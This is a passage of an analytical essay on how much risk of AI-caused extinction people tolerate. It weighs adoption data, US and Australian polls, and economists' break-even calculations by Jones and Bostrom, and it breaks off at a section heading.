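HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 55% of respondents to the Quinnipiac survey expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% the year before. Since only 27% had never used it, at least about a quarter of American adults must have used AI while expecting it to do them more harm than good. Using AI therefore probably doesn't mean that people approve of the technology as a whole. They may expect much of the harm to come from what others do with AI, which would affect them whether or not they used it themselves.

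### Products that people would rather nobody had

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people use products that they wish did not exist. The economists asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that much or less. Students therefore risked missing a good offer if they asked for too much, or getting a bad one if they asked for too little.

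They then changed what everyone else would do. In one version, the researchers also asked other participants at the same university to deactivate their accounts, and some presumably would. In another, all participants on the campus would deactivate together. A positive figure below is what the average student needed to be paid, and a negative one is what the average student would pay to have the platform switched off:

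| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | $55 | $47 |
| The user, and some others on campus | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone on campus (users' answers) | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone on campus (including non-users' answers) | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues asked people why they kept using a platform they wanted switched off. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side that the researchers included for comparison.

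Economists normally measure a product's value to people while holding everyone else's use fixed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report that both platforms benefit students by this measure, but produce a net loss once the harm to non-users is included.

This evidence is limited because college students use social media heavily, and they may feel differently about a four-week break on campus than about abolishing a platform for good. 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Even so, no one could have inferred these preferences from the number of accounts alone.

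Some of the same economists ran a similar test on AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The researchers asked how much each parent would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription worth $60 for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in the area used AI. The amount parents would pay rose by more than 60% as that share went from 20% to 80%.

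In the main experiment, the researchers told 993 American parents that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. They also told about half of the parents about a field experiment in which high school students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. On average, the parents who heard about this risk came to think that unrestricted AI use damages such skills, while the others still thought it helps. Hearing about the risk hardly changed what parents would pay for the subscription, but 57% of those who heard about it said they would prefer a world in which no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

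This comes close to a direct test of the claim that people who know a product is risky and use it anyway have accepted the risk. The parents learned of a danger, believed it and wanted the same product as much as before. The danger fell on their own children, so their share of it was far larger than a billionth. The researchers attribute the result to a rat race, in which parents fear that their child will fall behind if they hold back while other teenagers use AI. They checked whether parents instead took wide use as a sign of quality, and found that what parents knew about other teenagers' use had little effect on how good they thought AI was.

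Lower test scores are a much smaller harm than extinction, and parents might well stop buying if they learned of a lethal danger. But developers face similar pressure, as do countries that fear falling behind their rivals.

Reports of high adoption can add to this pressure. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, compares students' use of AI to binge drinking. Some colleges found that warnings about heavy drinking made students think everyone was doing it and encouraged them to join in. Students who believe that nearly everybody uses AI for coursework may also feel they have to use it to keep up. A headline about 900 million users could similarly lead more people to use AI. Many adults also feel they have little choice. In the Talker Research poll, 46% said AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape, and another 29% saw it mostly as something that social media or work pushed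 on them.

### Political inaction as acceptance

One could reply that people who can't stop AI by refusing to buy it can still try to stop it through politics, and that if they don't try, perhaps they accept the risk.

The best evidence for this reply is The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI among their top two issues.

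The figures don't fully support the headline. Voters could choose only two issues, and someone who chose prices and health care may still find the risk of extinction intolerable. They may think it is far off, or that no politician can do anything about it. One vote also has about as little effect as one cancelled subscription, and voters can choose a safer policy only if a candidate offers one. Their silence about the risk would be better evidence of acceptance if they had rejected a serious proposal to reduce it.

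People may also not hold the belief firmly. If 27% of voters think extinction likely, and 25% think so but leave AI out of their top two priorities, then only about 2% think so and rank AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded and the comparison is rough, but expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to a voter's priorities. Perhaps many of those voters gave a quick answer to a strange question and did not think about it again. If so, they haven't weighed the risk and decided to accept it.

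Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for The Argument, think the danger is still too theoretical to move voters and that opinion could shift quickly once the danger becomes real. Jain compared this with abortion, where polls before 2022 did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans, because voters reacted only once it had happened. The survey contains a hint of this pattern, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already had the most effect. Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make AI a priority, and for extinction risk that would have to be a smaller crisis that came first.

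Voters who do not rank AI as their top issue may still want limits on it. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Voters who want strict regulation and don't get it have put up with the result, which is weaker than agreeing to it.

### What adoption does reveal

Adoption is much better evidence about everyday failures, such as wrong answers and wasted time. The user suffers most of the harm, usually notices it, and can avoid it by stopping. Someone whose chatbot invents a legal case can check the next answer or go back to a search engine. This is the trial and error that Starr had in mind, and it can happen many times a week. When people say they seldom trust AI but keep using it, we can reasonably conclude that they find its ordinary mistakes tolerable for the tasks they give it.

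Adoption is also evidence of benefits. In a Gallup poll reported by Fortune (2026), about two-thirds of workers whose organisations had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity. People can be wrong about their productivity, but they have some reason to notice if a tool wastes their time, and they do drop tools they dislike. A survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, also reported by Fortune (2026), found that over half of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous month and done the work by hand. The number of employees with access to AI is therefore a poor measure of its value, and continued use by people who could do without it is a better one.

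This test misses some everyday harms because they build up slowly or fall on someone other than the user. A person who uses AI to write scam messages has no reason to stop when the scam works. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) mathematically models a slower problem. Each person saves effort by leaving work to AI, and results may improve at first. Past a certain level of use, errors spread and people become less able to spot them, yet each person still gains by continuing. The model shows how such a decline could happen but isn't evidence that it has begun.

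Even the benefits depend on whether people imagine giving up a product alone or along with everyone else. On average, students want $55 to give up TikTok alone but would pay to have everyone, including themselves, give it up. Something similar may be true of parents who buy an AI subscription so that their child can keep up. An analyst weighing the benefits of AI against its risks therefore has to ask what people would pay for everyone to have it, as well as what they pay to have it themselves.

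## Calculating a tolerance from costs and benefits

An economist can calculate a tolerable risk of extinction without asking people to name one. The economist first infers from people's jobs and purchases how much they will give up for a slightly better chance of survival. The next step is to estimate the benefits AI may bring them and solve for the break-even risk, at which the expected loss equals the expected gain. Like Starr's method, this one starts from behaviour, but it can be applied before anyone has used AI or died from it.

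The inference rests on four premises. The first is that people's choices about small risks show how much they value survival. The second is that this value stays the same when everyone could die at once. The third is that analysts can estimate AI's benefits well enough to weigh them against the danger. The fourth is that a society should tolerate any risk whose total benefits exceed its total costs, regardless of who receives the benefits and who bears the costs.

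### What people pay for a little more safety

Suppose roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers on the ground and have an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. Among 10,000 roofers, the extra danger kills about one a year, and together they earn an extra $10 million for bearing it. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. Economists estimate such values from wages, spending on safety features such as air bags, and surveys.

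Advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2022) explain a statistical life with an example. If everyone's yearly chance of death falls by 1 in a million in a country of 310 million people, the country saves 310 statistical lives a year, though nobody can say whose. The value of a statistical life applies to such small reductions in risk, although many people take it for the price of a particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

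In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies such figures to AI. He spreads $10 million over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. The ratio is still roughly six with newer data, using $13.2 million for 2023 and consumption of about $56,000.

### Jones's break-even risk

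In Jones's simplest model, a society chooses how long to run an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year but also has some yearly chance of killing everyone. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% from then on. The expected cost is the chance of extinction times the value of the years people would lose, each worth six years' consumption. The society breaks even when

6 × yearly risk = 10%, so yearly risk ≈ 1.7%

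At a risk of 1% a year the AI is worth running, and at 2% the society should never switch it on.

The tolerable risk is 1.7% only at the start. It falls as people get richer, because another 10% of consumption matters less to them and another year of life matters more. How fast it falls depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk of 1% a year, the society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six at the start. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years. Consumption is then 55 times as high if the society survives, but the total risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%.

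Jones's second model is a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds. Even infinite wealth justifies only a modest risk, because wealth can improve life only up to a limit when γ is above 1. If γ is 2, and we rate death at 0 and life with infinite wealth at 7, the average American's life already rates 6. Infinite wealth could therefore add only the last seventh. With later years discounted, ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that seventh without AI, so AI would add only a fourteenth. The break-even risk is therefore 1 in 14, or 7.1%.

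With Jones's other numbers held fixed, the formula for infinite wealth reduces to

break-even risk = 1 / [γ × (6γ − 5)]

In this table, only γ changes from row to row:

| γ | Value of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of today's | 100% |
| 1.5 | about 1/3 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.8% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing because it would justify any gamble short of certain annihilation, and he notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. However, he assumes γ rather than estimating it. If AI brings 10% growth instead of infinite wealth, the break-even risks fall slightly, to 4.9% for a γ of 2 and 1.9% for a γ of 3.

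### If AI also lengthens lives

An AI that could do all this might also cure diseases. If it halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the break-even risk in Jones's model with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29% for a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for a γ of 3. In the model, extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does, and they would justify a risk of about 25% even if AI made nobody richer.

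The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this further by considering only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

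(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If people would gain only 20 years, the limit is 33.3%.

The 97% limit falls quickly as Bostrom relaxes his assumptions, and he does not recommend a gamble that large. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years to them now and 40 years about 18, so the limit drops to roughly 44%.

Letting people wait matters even more. If safety researchers can cut the risk by a tenth each year, people in Bostrom's basic timing model, without discounting, should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing the benefits. If researchers can halve the risk every year, people should wait until it falls to about 3%. Starting from a 50% risk,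 *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives waits of 9.4 years in the slower case and 3.9 years in the faster one.

A break-even risk calculated by comparing building AI with never building it is therefore only an upper limit on the risk a society should tolerate. A patient may prefer a dangerous operation to none and still wait for a better surgeon. Jones also agrees, and says calculations like his apply once waiting can no longer lower the risk.

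### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much making it safer is worth. As in the chatbot user example, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In the main case, the risk is 1% over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

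Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also use a growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even small extinction risks from AI. In some of their scenarios, people would be better off not developing such AI at all.

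The runs with zero spending also imply a tolerance. If the risk in Jones's main case were 0.1% over the decade, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, no spending to reduce it would be worthwhile. But this tolerance depends on the price of safety, so if researchers found a cheaper way to reduce the risk, people with the same values should no longer accept it.

### From one roofer to everyone

The EPA (2024) uses the value of a statistical life for policies that slightly reduce people's chance of death, and its guidelines say that the value should ideally come from the people affected. An extinction risk of several per cent is hundreds of times larger than the risk a roofer takes, and it affects everyone. Scaling the value up in proportion to the risk gives absurd results. It implies that a roofer who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would accept $10 million for certain death. Jones's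 models avoid this result. In them, when γ is 2, no amount of money would persuade the average American to accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of dying.

But the roofer's wage compensates only for the risk of the roofer's own death, which would leave family, friends and a society behind. Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's odds are the same, and that many people feel the two are different. If a government picked 7% of its citizens by lottery and killed them to make the rest infinitely rich, almost everyone would call it mass murder, although each citizen would face about the same odds as in Jones's gamble. Extinction seems even worse, because the lottery leaves survivors. If people valued avoiding extinction at twice what they would pay to avoid their own death alone, the acceptable risk would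 fall from 7.1% to 3.8%.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom leaves out future people but says a full judgement would have to consider more than the interests of the living. Jones's 2023 models include future people but discount later years. With γ at 2, lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% a year cuts the break-even risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. The tolerable risk approaches zero as the rate does, because an endless future is at stake.

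If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight instead raises the break-even risk, to above 90%, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. Part of this rise comes from population growth, but Jones shows that the effect doesn't depend on it. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, a planner who counts all years equally would accept a 50% chance of extinction.

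Including future people can therefore raise or lower the tolerance. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, while selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. In Jones's paper, which considers only how much to spend on safety, counting one future generation raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

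Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on the full weight of future generations, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to guard against catastrophes. This is a good reason for a government to start with the harm to people alive today, but it doesn't show that their deaths would be the only loss in an extinction.

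### Who gains, and how much

Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and so should be more willing to gamble. In his simplest model, with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average breaks even at a 4% yearly risk of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average breaks even at 0.8%. Bostrom likewise expects the old, the sick and the poor to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. People's actual views need not follow these calculations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

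Everyone faces the same extinction risk, so any single limit imposes some people's trade-off on others. Hansson objected to this kind of trade-off between people. Jones's models also assume the same 10% growth for everyone. But if AI makes a person neither richer nor longer-lived, that person's break-even risk is zero, however much the average person gains.

No one has observed the benefits either. American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones assumes a deliberately generous 10% with AI. Assuming 5% instead would lower his starting tolerance from 1.7% to 0.8% a year. He calls the yearly risks in his example, 1% and 2%, "completely made up".

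The risk of going without AI is also uncertain. In a paper quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that such models often treat a world without new technology as perfectly safe. If dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the total risk by 2100 is about 7%. An AI that removed all of them immediately could bring a 7% extinction risk of its own without making humanity less likely to reach 2100. But this calculation also depends on a benefit that nobody has measured.

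### Why calculate at all?

Defenders of these calculations can reply that every decision about AI relies on such assumptions, and that a calculation at least makes them visible. Under Jones's formula, someone who would accept a 20% chance of extinction for infinite wealth must put γ below about 1.4, which means that an extra dollar keeps more than a third of its value when consumption doubles. If they don't believe that, they should lower the 20% or explain which other benefit they have in mind. Jones uses his models to study how the answer changes with the assumptions.

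Refusing to put a value on lives does not avoid the problem either. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped doing so when setting clean air rules for fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier estimates were too uncertain. The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the method for valuing lives, told Newsday that this amounted to valuing the expected lives saved at zero.

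This reply defends the method well as a check on people's reasoning, but it gives less support to any particular limit, because readers who can see γ still have no way to tell which value is right. Researchers could ask people in surveys what odds they would accept for given benefits, but then the tolerance would come from the survey rather than from the calculation.

### The answer to the test question

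Spreading each break-even risk evenly from 2027 to 2100 gives these yearly tolerances:

| What the calculation assumes | Break-even risk in total | Per year, in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite wealth, discounting close to zero | close to 0% | close to 0 |
| Infinite wealth, γ of 3 | 2.6% | 3.5 |
| Infinite wealth, γ of 2 | 7.1% | 10 |
| Infinite wealth and half the death rate, γ of 2 | 30.4% | 49 |
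| Lives of 1,400 years, only people now alive count | 97.1% | 469 |

For someone who counts only the gain in wealth and sets γ at 2 or 3, the tolerable risk is about 3.5 to 10 in 10,000 a year. But Jones's gamble happens all at once, so the whole 2.6% or 7.1% risk would fall in the year of the launch.

Cost-benefit calculation does poorly on most of the five tests. It can include everybody's interests, even those of future people, but it gives nobody a say, and the values come from American data. The roofers probably knew that roofs are dangerous, and some could have found other work, but they did not know about a risk from AI and could not refuse one. The method is weakest on relevance, because the roofers' wages reflect small risks to one person at a time. It does better on independence, because an economist with no stake in AI can do the calculation, and Jones declared no interests in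 his 2023 paper. But a developer could use the same formula, choose a γ of 1 and justify almost any risk.

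## Polls on acceptable odds

A government could ask people for their limits instead of inferring them from wages and purchases. To turn the answers into a tolerance, it would have to assume that people have a limit in mind, or can form one when asked, and that a survey question can elicit it as a number. It would also need a way to combine thousands of different limits into one, and a reason to apply that one to everybody.

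### Asking instead of inferring

In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues tried polling people as an alternative to Starr's method. They gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants judged the present risk of each one, its benefit, and the level of risk that would be acceptable. They stated the acceptable level relative to the present one, for example that an activity ought to be ten times safer or could be twice as risky.

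The participants generally thought that the current risks of the activities on the list were too high. If Starr were right that society had already found acceptable balances by trial and error, they should have been content with most of those risks. They also saw little systematic relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefits. A relationship appeared only when the researchers used the levels of risk that participants considered acceptable, because participants would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. In that respect they agreed with Starr that benefits can justify risks.

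Starr had divided risks only into voluntary and involuntary ones. Fischhoff and colleagues asked about nine features of each risk, including how new it was, how well people understood it and whether it killed many people at once. These features reduced to two dimensions, which together predicted how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. An extinction caused by AI would be involuntary, new, poorly understood and as deadly as possible. If the pattern holds for AI, people will demand a much lower risk from it than from a familiar danger with similar benefits.

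Members of one civic organisation don't represent a whole country, and they answered in multiples rather than probabilities. "Ten times safer" has a definite meaning for driving because governments count road deaths. But if two people want AI to be 100 times safer, and one puts the present chance of extinction at 20% and the other at 0.1%, their limits are 0.2% and 0.001%. Without an accident record, researchers have to ask people directly what probability they would accept.

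Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein named this line of research in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, but other researchers questioned whether it could settle policy. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed work in psychology, sociology and political science and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk in a heated public debate.

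### Worry, likelihood and acceptable odds

Many polls on AI measure worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone may be concerned because they think a catastrophe is likely, or because they would not accept even a remote chance of one, so two people who answer "very concerned" could differ a thousandfold in the risk they would accept.

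Other polls ask how likely a catastrophe is. 27% of American voters told The Argument that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and one in four Australians told the pollster Roy Morgan in October 2025 that AI posed a risk of extinction within two decades. These answers are risk estimates, and are hard to compare even as estimates, because a person who puts the chance at 0.1% could truthfully say there is a risk but would hardly call extinction likely.

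Lay estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's estimates of the chance of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment averaged 50.5%. The median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and they picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number.

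To learn what risk people would accept, a pollster has to ask something like "would you accept a 1% chance of this harm in return for that benefit?" Hardly any AI polls include such a question, and the clearest answers come from Australia.

### What 933 Australians would accept

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) questioned 933 Australians in 2025. The psychologist Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

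- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The question about a ten-year delay is more informative than a question about worry because it involves a trade-off. Most respondents would give up a decade of advanced AI to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, they should refuse, because about 22% of people would die during the decade and miss the benefits. The respondents may doubt that AI will bring such benefits, or they may care about more than their own survival. Hopes of benefiting personally from AI can hardly explain the support for a 50-year delay, since many respondents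 would not live to see it end.

Support for a delay doesn't show the highest risk a person would accept, however. Someone who prefers 0.5% to 5% might still find 0.5% far too high, or might find 5% acceptable but choose to wait because waiting seems to have few drawbacks.

The question about the climate and longer lives comes closest to measuring risk tolerance. Bostrom's calculation would justify a risk of up to 33.3% for 20 more years of life. Half of the Australians rejected a 1% risk for the same 20 years plus a solved climate. Either they put a much higher value on avoiding a catastrophe than such a calculation allows, or they did not believe the offer.

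The other half would apparently accept 1% or more, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for airline safety. If all of them would accept it, at least 44% of respondents must have given both answers. Noetel gives no time span for the 1%. If we spread it from 2027 to 2100 and assume the catastrophe kills everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals the risk from taking about 4,100 commercial flights a year, or eleven a day.

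One explanation is that people give up nothing by asking for airline safety in a survey. They may take "as safe as a plane" to mean "very safe", without knowing that the chance of dying on a flight is 1 in 30 million. They may also have pictured ordinary AI products, where the danger is a bad diagnosis or a car crash. The other question included a benefit in return for the risk, and someone could reasonably insist on airline safety from a chatbot but accept a larger risk for 20 more years of life. The two answers are consistent if they concern different trade-offs, but a government that relied only on the first would badly misjudge what half of the respondents said they would accept.

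### How Noetel gets 4,000

Noetel's headline compares the public's demand for airline safety with forecasts of AI catastrophe. Airline accidents kill about 150 people a year, and Noetel says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher according to expert forecasters and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. The article omits the calculation, but we can reconstruct it fairly closely. The forecasts it quotes, 2% and 12% by 2100, match those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest.

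In that contest, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters with strong records put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, of which 0.38% was extinction. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 800 million ≈ 44 million

Over 75 years, that comes to about 590,000 deaths a year, or roughly 4,000 times the airline figure. This equals about five full Dreamliners a day, the image Noetel uses. The AI experts in the contest put the chance of catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%. For them, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 28,000, close to Noetel's 30,000.

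The 4,000 appears to be a ratio of expected deaths worldwide. The ratio is different for one person's risk. On the lower forecast, a person's yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is about 2,200 times the risk of a single flight, or about 220 times the risk of ten flights. "As safe as aviation" could mean any of these comparisons. None of the ratios reflects how differently the deaths would occur, since the 590,000 is an average over many years with no deaths and perhaps one with billions.

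Even a 220-fold gap is large, and it supports Noetel's main point that current forecasts of AI risk exceed what most respondents say they expect. But the gap depends on the forecasts as much as on the survey, and would halve if forecasters halved their estimates.

### The polls of September 2026

SARA's technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The debate has intensified greatly since then. In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together. Several pollsters surveyed Americans that month.

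In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. The poll also found that 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to pause its development.

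We can learn slightly more about tolerance from these two answers together than from either alone. Two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance of destruction, but only 48% backed a pause, so at least 18% or so saw that chance and did not back a pause. Some of them may have accepted the risk. Others may have been unsure, or may have thought a pause would fail because other countries would carry on. Even if all of them had accepted the risk, we could not derive an acceptable probability from their answers, because "moderate" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another.

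AP-NORC asked adults about the pace of AI development without mentioning a pause (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In the Quinnipiac University Poll, which offered four options, more people chose to slow AI development than to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

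A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, had commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Support for stopping therefore ranged from 30% to nearly two-thirds, and much of the difference probably comes from the alternatives on offer:

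| Poll | What people could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported by Landymore | Pause, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options, including "stop until safety can be evaluated" and "slow down" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast |
| Future of Life Institute | Support or oppose a pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |

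When a poll has no option for slowing down, many people who want that may choose a pause as the closest option. The year between the surveys could also explain some of the difference, although other polls suggest that Americans became more worried over that time.

These polls are good evidence that most Americans want more caution than they think they are getting, but they don't measure how much more. Someone who would accept a 1% chance of extinction but believes it is 10% will answer "too fast", and so will someone who would accept one in a million but believes it is 0.1%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That question did include a tradeoff, but it didn't specify how long the delay would be or how strict the standards would be.

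The answers also reflect many concerns besides extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He may have wanted AI to slow down as much as anyone who feared extinction, but his answer would do little to help set a limit on extinction risk.

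### Problems of measurement

A better questionnaire could ask directly what chance of extinction people would tolerate. It would still have several problems, most of which already affect polls about likelihood.

The relevant probabilities may be too small for a poll's response scale. In the survey behind *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people gave the chance that AI would cause human extinction "in the next decade or two" by moving a slider from 0 to 100% in steps of 1%. Anyone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose between zero and a figure ten times too high. The problem would be worse in a poll about tolerable risk, because many regulators set their limits on an individual's risk of death far below 1%, and a slider like this one could not record such a limit.

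The slider also started at zero, so a skipped question could look the same as a firm belief that extinction was impossible. The next slider, for how much extinction would affect society, started at "negligible", so anyone who skipped it could have been recorded as giving that answer. In a poll on tolerance, an untouched slider would look like a demand for zero risk. Requiring people to move the slider, and adding a "don't know" button, would solve most of this problem.

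Some people might choose zero deliberately, and their reasons could be unclear. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Some of them may have been unwilling to accept any risk of extinction. Others may have objected to the technology for different reasons, or refused to bargain over human survival. If pollsters count all of them as having a limit of zero, they will record some objections to the question as risk limits. If they leave them out, the remaining respondents will look more tolerant than the public is.

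People also tend to react to the kind of harm more than to its size. The Future of Life Institute asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Of those polled, 66% said so about possible human extinction, 65% about the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology, and 61% about the transformation of human society and values. Extinction scored only five points higher than social transformation, though it would be far worse than any change people survived. However, the poll didn't measure how strong people thought each reason was, and two reasons can both be good without being equally strong. A poll on tolerance could test whether answers depend on the size of the risk by asking half the sample about a 1% risk and the other half about a 0.01% risk. If both groups gave much the same answer, the poll would be weak evidence of what odds people accept.

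Small changes in a question's wording can affect answers as much as large changes in the risk. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 76% prioritised safety in AI and 12% innovation. Yet about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll called it highly important for the government to promote innovation. Respondents had to pick one in the first poll but could call everything important in the second. Roy Morgan asked Australians whether AI creates more problems than it solves, and then whether it does so in their own lives. In Victoria, agreement was eight percentage points lower on the second question, at 56%.

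Question order may also affect the answers. Before giving their overall position, people in the Future of Life Institute's survey read a description of superhuman AI and considered long lists of its benefits and risks. They had more information than people asked without any introduction, but the risks may have been freshest in their minds when they answered. Pollsters can check for this by varying the order of the lists between respondents.

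Even if everyone answers a poll carefully, somebody has to choose a single figure to represent their answers. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%.

Tolerances could be even more lopsided. Suppose nine people would accept a risk of one in a million and a tenth person would accept 10%. The mean is about 1%, ten thousand times what the other nine people would accept. The median is one in a million, which is what a majority vote would produce. But because everyone faces the same risk of extinction, even a limit set at the median can expose up to half of the public to more risk than they say they would bear. Choosing between the mean, the median and the limit of the most cautious tenth of the public is a question of fairness that polling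 cannot answer.

### Why polls are still worth having

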